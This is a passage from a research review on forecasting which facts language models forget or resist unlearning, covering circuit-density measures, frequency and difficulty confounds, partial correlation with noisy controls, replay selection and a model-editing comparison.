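In a test on 40 TOFU samples, MRD was lower for samples that were frequent or had a high initial probability. Feng and colleagues attribute the effect of probability to its place in the denominator. But the denominator is a log-probability, which approaches zero as the probability approaches 100%. If noise lowers a token's log-probability by 0.01, the relative change is about 100% for a token with a probability of 99%, but about 1% for one with a probability of 37%. For the same change in log-probability, the division therefore gives confident answers a higher MRD,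 contrary to their explanation. Confident answers can have a lower MRD only if noise changes their log-probabilities much less.

When CUD's developers put both scores on a scale where higher means harder, the correlation between them was −0.27. They interpret this as a sign that the scores capture different things. They may be right, but two scores meant to predict the same outcome would normally agree at least a little. Given this negative correlation, the scores can't both correlate with the true difficulty at more than about 0.60. To compare them directly, researchers could compute both scores on the same samples, remove each sample separately, and see which score better predicts the number of updates each removal takes.

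### Difficulty depends on the method

Such a comparison would have to cover several unlearning methods, because a fact that survives one may be removed by another. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to predict from the text alone which answers would survive. They built one graph of names that occur together in the Harry Potter books, and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators. Their main measure adds up points for the names in a prompt, with more points for names closer to the most prominent characters or senators. A prominent name adds 1 point, and a name two links away adds $0.85^2$, or about 0.72.

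Before unlearning, models recalled more from high-scoring prompts, with average correlations between score and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. These fell to 0.16–0.33 after WHP, which trains the model to continue the unwanted text with generic wording. They became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, after GA+KL, which raises the loss on the unwanted text much as GradDiff does. GA+KL reversed the sign in all eight combinations of four models and two subjects.

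A score with a fixed direction would therefore be wrong for one of these methods. The CUD paper reports that its score is stable across five methods, but WHP isn't one of them.

Shah and colleagues also rewrote prompts to change their scores while keeping the question the same. Naming more people and things raised recall from 11% to 69% under WHP but lowered it from 13% to 4% under GA+KL. They regard this as causal evidence that links between facts affect what survives. However, it is causal evidence about prompts, because adding names gives the model more clues without changing the fact's connections inside the model.

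Their forecast of which prompts would leak reached an AUC of up to 0.834 on held-out prompts, so at best it ranked a leaking prompt above a non-leaking one about 83% of the time. The researchers wrote each question in four versions, so this score could be too optimistic if versions of the same question were in both the training and held-out sets.

The same data can be easier to remove from one model than from another, so the text alone can't determine how strongly a fact resists removal. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the algorithms fixed and changed only the model. Models that kept different knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on three types of response in six orders before unlearning one type. In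 four orders, only the targeted type declined, and in the other two a second type declined as well. The number of training examples would be the same for all six models, so a circuit measure might predict differences here that frequency can't.

### Hidden or removed

All of these forecasts assume that the removal score measures whether a fact was actually removed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) found that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) likewise reports that models can pass standard tests of forgetting but fail when the questions change.

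A sample with a high removal score may therefore just be easy to suppress. The circuit evidence would fit this explanation, since blocking a few shared edges could stop many answers while leaving the facts in place. CUD would then still be useful, but it would predict how easily a model's answers can be suppressed rather than how firmly the facts are stored.

Whether a predictor seems to work can also depend on the test. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, frequency had little effect on the question scores but a large effect on the biographies. *ShadowBench* (2026) found that associations survived unlearning in different forms for popular and obscure subjects, so a test that detects only one form could rank the two groups wrongly. A study of removal difficulty should therefore use indirect questions as well as the new wordings and brief retraining recommended earlier for measuring forgetting.

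### What carries over to ordinary forgetting

Unlearning trains on the very fact it is meant to damage, and ordinary training usually doesn't. In the notation of the formula for one training step, raising the loss on fact $j$ changes its logits by

$$\Delta f(x_j) \approx \eta\,\Theta(x_j, x_j)\, g_j$$

This depends on the fact's overlap with itself, whereas the damage from an ordinary update depends on its overlap with the new data.

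The two can rank facts in opposite orders. In the earlier example with Lyon and Paris, the update damaged an old fact with state $(1, 1)$ and left one with state $(1, -2)$ unchanged. The states' overlaps with themselves are 2 and 5. If the gradients $g_j$ are the same size, a step of unlearning moves the second fact two and a half times as far, so the fact that the update left unchanged is easier to remove.

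Unlearning also differs from ordinary continual pretraining in how it protects other knowledge. Most unlearning methods include a retain set, so a fact can resist removal because it shares weights with knowledge that the retain set protects. Continual pretraining has no such protection unless the developer adds replay. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model pushed too far in unlearning ignores the whole prompt and produces nonsense. Every fact then fails, so scores for single facts are no longer useful.

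Frequent facts resist removal, but Yao and colleagues found that well-learned concepts lost more in later training. This apparent conflict over the effect of memory strength may, as with the multiple-choice results above, come largely from how forgetting is scored. Studies of unlearning mostly measure whether the model still gives the answer, not how far the answer's logit falls.

CUD's design would transfer to ordinary updates more easily than its results. A researcher could find the facts that several such updates damaged most and least, build reference circuits from them, and use those circuits to score facts about other subjects before a new update. The researcher could then run unlearning on one copy of the model and the new update on another to see whether the same facts are fragile in both.

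## Controlling for frequency, difficulty and other confounds

Models usually learn a fact better when it appears more often in their training data. If frequent facts also develop denser circuits, density will correlate with learning even if the two have no other connection. A circuit measure that predicts learning could then add little to a count of how often the model was trained on the fact. Anything else that affects both the circuit and the outcome, such as the fact's difficulty, could cause the same problem.

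### How internal measures reflect exposure

The clearest evidence that frequency shapes a model's internals comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. For some relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, a single linear formula approximates what a model computes between reading the subject and giving the object:

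$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the model's internal state at the subject, in a middle layer, and $o$ is its final state just before the answer. The same $W$ and $b$ apply to every subject in the relation. Researchers call this formula a linear relational embedding. They estimate $W$ by averaging the gradients of $o$ with respect to $s$ over eight examples.

The researchers tested a formula by using it to edit the model. For example, they changed the state for Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The formula's causality score is the share of these edits that work. In the OLMo models, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. It correlated less with the separate counts for subjects (0.66) and objects (0.59).

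The score was typically above 0.9 once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (which has six billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that had passed the threshold by an early checkpoint already had high scores at that checkpoint, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than how long the model has trained.

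Merullo and colleagues also fitted a regression on OLMo that predicts how often an object appears in the training text from how well the linear formula works for it. When they applied this regression to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's accuracy and the log-probability of the answer. Internal measures can therefore carry information about frequency that a model's answers don't, so controlling for the model's score isn't enough to remove the effect of frequency from a circuit study.

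This result is much weaker for single facts. Estimates of how often a particular subject and object appear together were barely better than guessing the average. It is unknown whether circuit density reflects frequency as strongly as these formulas do. Researchers could test this by extracting circuits from a model with public training text and correlating their density with frequency counts from that text.

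Internal states also reflect when a model last trained on something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B in sequence on six sets of questions about people, with a random string in place of each name. A linear probe could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names it had not been fitted on. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of five moved that set's average internal state further towards the recent end, so the signal depends on the amount of training as well as recency. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in loss, confidence or the size of the internal states did not fully explain the signal.

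Reshuffling the training text rules out recency as a confound for the invented concepts, but recency could be a serious confound for real facts, which may have appeared at very different points in training.

### How much simple predictors explain

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) give the best early estimate of how well simple properties of the text predict learning and forgetting. They trained five small GPT-2-style models from scratch, each with different starting weights and a different order of text, and tracked how well the models predicted a million tokens of unseen text. For each token, they recorded its age of acquisition (the point at which the model had made half of its eventual improvement) and its forgettability (the total of all later periods in which the prediction got worse).

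They then predicted both outcomes with a regression, adding one property of the text at a time. The table shows the share of variance that each step explains:

| Predictor added | Age of acquisition | Forgettability |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the token | 76.3% | 8.3% |
| Its probability given the previous four tokens | +0.1 | +14.9 |
| Length and frequency of the context, variety of contexts | +0.2 | +1.3 |
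| Part of speech and position within the word | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| All predictors | 78.1% | 27.2% |

Frequency explains most of the variation in when a model learns to predict a token, but little of the variation in forgetting. Forgettability in one training run had an average correlation of 0.79 with forgettability in another, so the variation in forgetting is mainly systematic. Text properties such as frequency capture only about a quarter of it, so a circuit measure could improve forecasts of forgetting much more than forecasts of learning.

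These percentages may not carry over to facts. Token frequency varies widely, from "the" to words that hardly ever occur, and frequency will explain less among facts that all appear about equally often. Chang and colleagues point out that a worse prediction for one token doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost any knowledge.

Frequency doesn't fully determine learning either. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* reports an experiment with an artificial language in which otherwise identical facts were randomly assigned one of two kinds of evidence. For some facts, a short stretch of preceding text was enough to tell the right answer from a wrong one, while others needed a longer stretch. Among the facts that the models learned earliest, those that needed the longer stretch took about 4.3 times as many training steps as those that needed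 only the short one. In a second experiment, with three transformer designs and two artificial languages, they took 1.75 to 2.86 times as many. Because of the random assignment, confounds can't explain the delay.

Real facts don't follow a simple rule either. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a copy of Wikipedia with every mention of each person, place and thing marked, including indirect ones such as "the team". They tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it generally learned frequent facts better than rare ones. But its answers went from right to wrong for 5.2% of the facts it had seen at least 1,000 times, and from wrong to right for 8% of those it had seen ten times or fewer.

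Frequent facts were also forgotten more overall than rare ones, but this doesn't show that frequency makes facts easier to forget. The percentages appear to be shares of all the facts in each group, and a model that has learned more of the frequent facts has more of them to forget. For example, if it had learned 60% of the facts seen at least 1,000 times, the 5.2% forgotten would be about one in twelve of the facts it had learned.

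The type of fact and its wording also mattered. The model learned the most facts about countries in the last fifth of the period tested, and the most about religions in the fifth before that. Among frequent facts, those it got right had appeared with both the subject and the answer named explicitly more often than those it got wrong.

Even the direction of the effect of frequency can depend on how researchers define learning. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked strings of three different frequencies. When memorisation was defined by a fixed loss threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string after 6 passes, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. Two other definitions reversed this order. One of them counts a string as memorised only when the model predicts it better than it could from the context alone, which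 is a stricter standard for frequent strings.

In two studies of how children learn words, language models had some predictive value on their own but did not improve predictions once the analysis included word frequency. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) found that Spanish-speaking children learned nouns later if the nouns were harder for language models to predict, with correlations of up to 0.31. Once the regression included frequency and word length, the models' predictions added nothing. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), models trained on one child's language environment were slightly better than a baseline at predicting which words the child could say. Frequency alone did slightly better than the models, and after the researchers accounted for it, adding the model made the predictions worse.

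An internal measure did better in a study that balanced frequency by design. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied which passages Pythia models learn to recite word for word. They split each change in a passage's loss $\ell(x)$ into contributions from the different parts of a training step:

$$\Delta \ell(x) = -\,\|\Phi(x)\|\;\|u\|\;\cos(\Phi(x), u)$$

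Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step, and $u$ is the part of the step that comes from one source, such as the rest of the training text. The size of $\Phi(x)$ measures how sensitive the loss is to weight changes in general, and the cosine between $\Phi(x)$ and $u$ shows whether $u$ lowers or raises it.

In the one-billion-parameter model, training on other text continually weakened the memorisation of passages that had appeared more than five times, but had almost no effect on average on those that had appeared five times or fewer. This could explain why some passages need many repetitions to be memorised and others don't. Frequent passages may stay memorised only because repetition keeps counteracting this weakening, so a high count doesn't guarantee that the model will retain a passage once the repetitions stop.

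The researchers then used a single early checkpoint to try to predict which of 128 passages the finished model would recite. Half of the passages had appeared more than five times, and memorised and unmemorised passages were equally common in both halves. In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss alone gave 84.4% accuracy on passages left out of the fit, the internal measures alone gave 75.0%, and the two together gave 90.6%. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding the internal measures to the loss raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

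This is some evidence that internal measures can add something to both frequency and the model's own score. But the gains are only about 8 and 14 passages out of 128. Passages seen six times and 6,000 times also count as equally frequent here, so the memorised ones may still have been repeated more often. And the measures come from gradients for whole passages, so they provide no direct evidence about circuit shape.

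### Which confounds the invented concepts control

At least eight properties could affect both the circuit for a concept and how well a model learns or keeps it. FICO, the dataset of invented concepts, fixes the most obvious one and leaves most of the others free to vary:

| Possible confound | How to measure it | In FICO |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures to the fact | Count the passages that state it | Fixed at 30 sentences per fact |
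| Facts per concept | Count them | Varies |
| Length and frequency of the answer | Count its tokens, and how often they occur in the training text | Varies |
| Initial logit | Score the answer before training | Varies, although the names are new |
| Plausibility given known facts | Score the answer before training, with the concept's other facts in the prompt | Varies |
| Relation type | Take it from the dataset | Varies |
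| Similarity to other training items | Compare the facts using a model that turns text into vectors | Varies |
| Circuit size | Count the components and edges | Varies |

Facts that appear equally often in training can still contain concept names and answers that appear at different frequencies. Over ten passes, each fact appears 300 times, so the name of a concept with two facts appears 600 times, and the name of one with five facts appears 1,500 times. If "animal" is the right answer for 20 concepts, it appears as an answer 6,000 times. The number of facts about a concept can also affect the circuit directly, because one circuit has to serve all of them.

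For real facts, it isn't obvious which frequency to control for. In the study of medical codes, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that a medical term's frequency in published papers had no clear effect on how fast the model learned its code (a hazard ratio of 0.96). The hazard ratio was 1.44 for the frequency of the code itself and 2.42 for disease annotations. Controlling only for term frequency would have missed most of the effect of exposure.

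People and places can also have several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same questions under different names, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". In a preliminary test with Pythia-12B, changing the name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of cases. Accuracy depended on how often that name appeared, and often also on how often the person or thing appeared under any name, so the analysis should include both counts. The invented concepts avoid this problem because each has only one name.

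The answers in FICO range from words such as "run" to phrases such as "four legs". A logit belongs to one token, and Yao and colleagues' definition of their score doesn't specify how it handles longer answers. Length may also matter for forgetting, because Chang and colleagues found that single-token words were the least likely to be forgotten. Repeating the analysis with only single-token answers would deal with both issues.

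Plausibility is harder to remove, because a model could guess that an invented creature barks if it has fur, four legs and an owner. Before training the model on these facts, a researcher could ask it what the creature can do, with and without the other facts in the prompt. The difference between the two log-probabilities of "bark" measures how much the other facts help the model infer the answer.

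Similarity to other concepts is the easiest missing control to add, because Yao and colleagues already computed it for their interference experiment, where concepts were harder to learn alongside similar ones. Their correlations of about 0.45 between circuit density and the two outcomes don't adjust for similarity or for any of the other properties that vary.

A new version of the dataset could settle some of these questions by randomising exposure and answers. Randomly giving each fact 10, 30 or 90 training sentences would show how much density depends on exposure. Shuffling the answers among concepts within each relation would keep the words and sentence templates the same, but plausibility would no longer predict the correct answer. If density still correlated with learning among facts with equal exposure and shuffled answers, neither exposure nor plausibility could explain the correlation.

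### Matching, stratification and partial correlation

Without randomisation, researchers have to adjust for confounds afterwards. One way is to match each concept that has a dense circuit with one that has a sparse circuit but the same number of facts, similarly common answers and similar values for other confounds, then compare how well the model learned the two. Matching requires few assumptions about how the confounds affect learning, but good matches become scarce as confounds are added. If eight properties are each classed as high or low, there are 256 combinations, so a set of 500 concepts has only about two per combination on average.

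Stratification compares concepts within groups. Half of FICO's concepts are concrete and half are abstract, so a researcher could compute the correlation between density and learning separately in each half. Suppose that concrete concepts averaged one standard deviation higher than abstract ones on both density and learning. The correlation across all the concepts would then be 0.2 even if density and learning were uncorrelated within each half. To produce a correlation of 0.45, the halves would have to differ by about 1.8 standard deviations on both measures, so this difference alone is unlikely to explain the result.

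When a confound varies by degree, comparing concepts within wide groups removes only part of its effect. Suppose that density and learning each have a correlation of 0.6 with how easy a concept is and are otherwise unrelated. They would then have a correlation of 0.36 with each other. If the values are normally distributed, splitting the concepts into easy and difficult halves would reduce this to about 0.17 within each half. With five equal groups, the typical correlation within a group would be about 0.05.

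Partial correlation avoids groups. The researcher predicts density from ease with a straight line, does the same for learning, and correlates what is left over. Let $X$ be density, $Y$ learning and $D$ ease. If density and learning have a raw correlation of 0.45, and ease has a correlation of 0.6 with each, the earlier formula for density and forgetting gives

$$r_{XY \cdot D} = \frac{0.45 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.6^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.64} \approx 0.14$$

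Using difficulty instead of ease would make both of its correlations −0.6 and give the same result. Ease alone would account for 36% of the variance in learning, and adding density would raise this to about 37%. Density alone would account for 20%, so its raw correlation with learning greatly overstates how much it adds once ease is included.

A regression can control for several confounds at once. *When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently* (2026) uses one to test whether a model forgets musical knowledge more when it learned that knowledge from text rather than another way. The regression controls for the model's initial gain on each item, because a larger gain leaves more to lose. A study of circuits could use the same design with density in place of the way of learning. It should control for the score after learning instead of the gain, because the learning and forgetting degrees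 share a term.

The 0.6 in the worked example is invented, but researchers could estimate the real value from existing data. Yao and colleagues trained four models, including GPT-2, on the same concepts, so a concept's average learning degree in the other three models could measure how easy it is to learn. This average would reflect plausibility, relation type and answer frequency together. If GPT-2's circuits still predicted GPT-2's learning after adjusting for this average, they would contain information that isn't just a property of the text.

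### When the control is a noisy measure

Any such measure of ease would be imperfect, and an imperfect control removes only part of a confound. Random error makes the measured ease correlate less with density and learning than true ease does, so the formula subtracts too little. If the measure has reliability $R$, and its errors are unrelated to everything else, the corrected partial correlation is

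$$\frac{r_{XY} - r_{XD}\, r_{YD}/R}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XD}^2/R)(1 - r_{YD}^2/R)}}$$

In the worked example, the whole effect disappears if the measure of ease has a reliability of 0.8, because the amount to subtract becomes $0.36/0.8 = 0.45$, the same as the raw correlation. The 0.14 that remained before this correction would then come entirely from error in the measure of ease. With 500 concepts, it would still be statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.23.

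*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that this problem is common in psychology, where researchers often claim that a new measure predicts something beyond what existing measures do. In the paper's simulations, false claims of this kind were most frequent with large samples and moderately reliable measures, and the false positive rate sometimes approached 100%.

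More data makes the problem worse because it reduces chance error but not the bias. Suppose again that density and learning are connected only through ease, that each has a true correlation of 0.6 with ease, and that the measure of ease has a reliability of 0.5. The partial correlation between density and learning would be 0.22 when it should be 0. About a third of studies with 50 concepts would find it significant, but almost all studies with 500 would.

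For the invented concepts, the counts of sentences, facts and tokens are exact, but the measures of plausibility and similarity are estimates. For real facts, the counts also contain errors. Gottesman and colleagues compared ways of finding every passage about a person, place or thing. When they searched for its main name and known aliases, ignoring capitalization, as few as 27% of the passages they found were about it. Searching for the exact main name raised this to 84%, and using their marked-up text raised it to over 97%.

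Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying property from several noisy measures of it. A simpler check is to report how unreliable the control would have to be to explain away the result. Setting the numerator of the corrected formula to zero gives this reliability as $r_{XD}\, r_{YD}/r_{XY}$. If the result disappears at a reliability of 0.8, as in the example, it is weak evidence unless the control is very accurate. If it disappears only at 0.3, ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain it.

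### When the circuit affects the control

Controlling for an additional variable can hide a real effect. Suppose that a denser circuit raises a fact's score after learning, with a correlation of 0.6, and that a higher score leads to a larger loss later, with a correlation of 0.75. If density and loss have no other connection, their correlation will be $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$. Controlling for the score reduces this to zero, even though density causes greater loss.

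A circuit score could correlate with later forgetting because the circuit affects forgetting, or because something else affects both. For example, strong learning could make circuits dense and also leave the model with more to lose. The correlations would be the same in either case, and no statistical adjustment can tell the two apart. An experiment could, by changing the circuit and checking whether later forgetting changes.

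Controlling for circuit size can also remove too much, because the numbers of components and edges determine a circuit's density. An analysis that holds both numbers fixed can test only the other measures of shape.

Choosing which facts to study can have the same effect as adding a control. Yao and colleagues' multiple-choice check used only questions the model had answered correctly before the later training. If well-formed circuits and easy questions both help a model answer correctly, then among the correctly answered facts, those with poorly formed circuits will more often have had easy questions. This could hide a real advantage of well-formed circuits or create a false disadvantage. The bias was probably small in that check because the model had answered 92% of the questions correctly, so few were excluded. It would be larger for a model that knew only a third of the facts.

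To study causes, researchers should control for properties that were fixed before the circuit formed, such as exposures, relation type, answer frequency and the initial logit. They should report results both with and without controls for the score after learning and the size of the circuit. Forecasters only need to predict the outcome. If the score after learning predicts forgetting as well alone as it does with circuit measures, they have no reason to extract the circuit, even if the circuit causes the forgetting.

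## Testing a forecast on new facts and using it to choose what to rehearse

A developer who wants to limit forgetting can replay some of the old training examples during an update, and a circuit measure could help choose which ones. Yao and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 Large, choosing the examples before the forgetting happened and then measuring what the model retained.

### Replaying the concepts with the densest circuits

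The model first learned the recent real-world facts from AntiLeakBench, which cover 7,140 concepts. Yao and colleagues then extracted a circuit for every concept, ranked the concepts by circuit density, and mixed the training sentences for the densest ones into the invented biographies. They chose density because it had correlated with forgetting in the experiment with invented names. For comparison, they also replayed random concepts and the concepts with the largest gradients, meaning those where more training would change the weights most.

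The table shows how often the right token ranked first after the biographies, in percent. Without replay, the figure was 1.93%.

| Share of concepts replayed | Random | Largest gradients | Densest circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.76 | 15.17 | 22.49 |
| 5% | 40.39 | 41.96 | 51.58 |
| 10% | 60.94 | 59.57 | 69.15 |
| 50% | 82.48 | 81.90 | 86.48 |

Choosing by density also gave the highest average logit at every ratio, and it most often placed the right token among the top five. Scoring all the concepts took 83.4 minutes on one GPU with circuits and 11.1 minutes with gradients. Ten GPUs in parallel cut the time for circuits to about 8 minutes, and the scoring has to be done only once.

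This is better evidence than the correlations. The circuits date from before the biographies, and the idea of ranking by density came from a different set of facts, so density was useful beyond the concepts that suggested it. However, both experiments used the same model and the same biographies.

### Which facts benefited

One percent of 7,140 concepts is about 71. If every concept has roughly the same number of test prompts, perfect recall of those 71 would add about one percentage point to accuracy. Replaying randomly chosen concepts added ten points and replaying those with the densest circuits added about twenty, so almost all of the gain must be on facts that the model did not rehearse. The same is true of the 10.7-point difference between the two methods.

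Without replay, the model got 98% of the prompts wrong, so nearly every concept was at risk and ranking them by risk did little to distinguish them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method works by protecting the concepts most at risk.

Replaying a few concepts may instead have maintained the model's general tendency to give this kind of answer. The multiple-choice test suggested that the model had kept some knowledge that didn't appear in its open answers. Replaying concepts with dense circuits might work especially well if those circuits share more edges with the circuits of other concepts. Reporting accuracy separately for replayed and unreplayed concepts would test whether the benefit extends to concepts that weren't replayed. If shared edges matter, the unreplayed concepts whose circuits overlap most with the replayed ones should recover most.

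If the explanation is right, the concepts most worth rehearsing are not necessarily the ones the model forgets most easily. Density could then work well for choosing what to rehearse even if it predicts forgetting poorly.

### What the comparison leaves out

Yao and colleagues say gradients gave weaker results because large gradients pick out weakly learned facts "with little to protect". By the same reasoning, a developer could replay the facts with the highest logits after learning. Choosing by density may already do this in part, since density rose with learning in the invented-names experiment. Another simple rule would be to replay the facts whose right answer leads the best wrong answer by the smallest margin. Both rules need only the model's outputs, so they would take less computation than gradients, but Yao and colleagues tested neither. The gradient rule was also a weak baseline,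 because it did slightly worse than random choice at the two higher ratios.

The selection rules may also differ in how much text they replay. The method selects concepts and replays all their sentences, but Yao and colleagues do not report how many sentences each rule selected. If concepts with more facts have denser circuits, choosing by density would replay more text. If accuracy under random replay rises linearly between the 1% and 5% ratios, replaying 2.5 times as many randomly chosen concepts would be enough to match the accuracy from choosing by density at 1%.

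Yao and colleagues also report no results from repeated runs. Jin and Ren note that random replay often has high variance, so a different random draw of 71 concepts might have done better or worse. Density led at all four ratios, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the four comparisons share one ranking and one trained model. Yao and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and acknowledge that they tested it only on GPT-2 Large and AntiLeakBench. They also used only one text for the later training.

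Even if the advantage holds up, replaying more concepts at random may be a better use of computation than choosing them by circuit. Random replay of 5% of the concepts kept 40% of the answers, nearly twice as many as replaying the densest 1%. Choosing by circuit makes the most sense when something other than computation limits replay, such as how much old data the developer is allowed to keep.

### Replay without circuits

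A developer can also wait to see what the model forgets. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, score each old example during the update by how much the model's loss on it has risen:

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{start}}(x)$$

One method scores each new example by taking the model's loss on it and subtracting the loss of a copy already trained on the new data. It then uses scores to choose old and new examples for the next training batch. At the start, no old example has a positive score, so the model trains on new text. The model replays more old examples as it begins to forget.

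They tested this on models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, then used the resulting choices to train models with 30 and 35 billion. When a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on legal text, its loss on general text rose by 0.071 with their method and by 0.125 when replay made up a fixed 10% of the training. Both versions learned the legal text about equally well and trained on the same number of tokens, although scoring the candidates took extra computation. A comparison of circuit replay with other rules should also give each rule the same number of tokens.

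This method responds to forgetting rather than forecasting it, so it needs access to a large pool of old examples throughout the update. A circuit forecast would be more useful if the developer had to choose a small set of examples beforehand. Other rules for choosing examples also need no circuit measures. *SuRe* (2025) reports strong results from keeping the most surprising examples, meaning those the model predicts badly. This seems to conflict with the claim that replaying weakly learned facts wastes space, although the rule and the tasks differ from those of Yao and colleagues. Jin and Ren replayed the examples that their forecaster expected the model to forget, which reduced forgetting more than random replay did. They had also tested the forecasts directly, so they knew how accurate the forecaster was as well as whether the replay worked.

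### A full test of the forecast

A direct test of a circuit forecast would predict how much the model retains of facts that were not used to build the forecasting rule. Before looking at any outcome, the researcher should write down how to compute the measure and at which checkpoint, because Méloux and colleagues found that changing just two extraction settings can produce an almost completely different circuit. Someone who tried 20 independent versions of a useless measure would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one that passed the usual 5% significance test. CEAP, from Wu and colleagues, is a sensible extraction method because it was stable without making its circuits less faithful.

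The next step is to split the data by concept. All the facts about a concept share one circuit, so if two of them are in the fitting set and the third is in the test set, the rule has in effect been fitted to the test case. Very similar concepts should also stay on the same side of the split. The invented concepts are easy to divide because Yao and colleagues tested only 500 of the 1,000. A researcher could build the rule on those 500, write test sentences for the other 500 from the same templates, and predict their results.

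The researcher then fits two rules to the first half of the data. One uses only easily obtained predictors: the score after learning, the controls from the previous section, and any record of past forgetting. The other adds the circuit measures. Medical researchers also have to judge what a new predictor adds when they propose a blood test for heart disease, because doctors already know several strong risk factors, including cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes (Cook, 2018, *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*). *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* recommends comparing the established predictors with the same predictors plus the new one. Testing the new predictor alone against the old ones would be misleading, because a weak predictor can add a lot if its information is new, and a strong one can add nothing if it repeats what the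 others contain.

On the second half, the researcher computes for each rule

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the final score of concept $i$, $\hat y_i$ the predicted score and $\bar y$ the average score in the fitting half. A rule that does worse than guessing this average gets a negative value. The difference between the two rules is the gain from the circuit measures.

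The researcher should report this gain with an interval and then repeat the test with other seeds, models and later datasets. The repeats are needed because all 500 concepts went through the same update and so provide only one example of an update. With five later datasets, the researcher could test the rules on each one after fitting them on the other four.

### What a gain of 0.02 would mean

Suppose the cheap predictors reach an $R^2$ of 0.30 on the 500 new concepts, and adding density raises it to 0.32. If the errors follow bell curves, an approximate 95% interval for the gain is

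$$0.02 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.68 \times 0.02}{500}} \approx 0.02 \pm 0.02$$

Here 0.68 is the share of the variance that remains unexplained, and 0.02 is the additional share that density explains. The true gain could be close to zero or as large as 0.04. An ordinary significance test can make the evidence for density look much stronger. If a regression fitted to 500 concepts had the same two values of $R^2$, with five baseline predictors that take little compute, the p-value for density would be about 0.0002.

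In practice, the forecasts would barely change. The typical error would shrink by 1.4%, and the rule would put 69.1% of random pairs of concepts in the right order, up from 68.4%. Suppose a developer chose to replay the 10% of concepts with the lowest predicted scores. Without replay, those concepts' actual scores would average 0.99 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.96 for concepts chosen using the predictors that take little compute.

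If the gain recurred across seeds, models and later datasets, we could conclude that circuit density adds a little predictive power to this particular baseline. That could be a reason to study circuits further, but extracting them routinely would be justified only if the improvement were worth the extra GPU time. The gain would not show that dense circuits make facts easier to forget.

A gain from adding density might not even show that density contains anything new, because of the problem with noisy controls that Westfall and Yarkoni describe. Suppose the baseline is a single measure of how easy each concept is, with a reliability of 0.7. If density correlates with true ease at 0.62 and has no other connection to the outcome, adding it would raise $R^2$ from 0.30 to 0.32 only because it measures ease a second time.

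### A warning from model editing

Research on model editing shows that a plausible internal measure can add little to a prediction. Editing changes a stored fact by altering some of the model's weights. ROME, an editing method, relies on causal tracing to select the layer to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model loses the answer, then restores the model's internal states at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact, which would be a reason to edit there.

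In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited 652 facts that GPT-J could recall, each at several layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, tracing results alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. At the layer ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

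ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain in this test. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It did best on a task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, where it added about 3 points with a p-value below 0.0001. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

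Hase and colleagues argue that where a model carries a fact during recall is a different question from where an edit would best change it, though they do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Circuit density could likewise describe how a model recalls a fact without predicting how an update will affect it.

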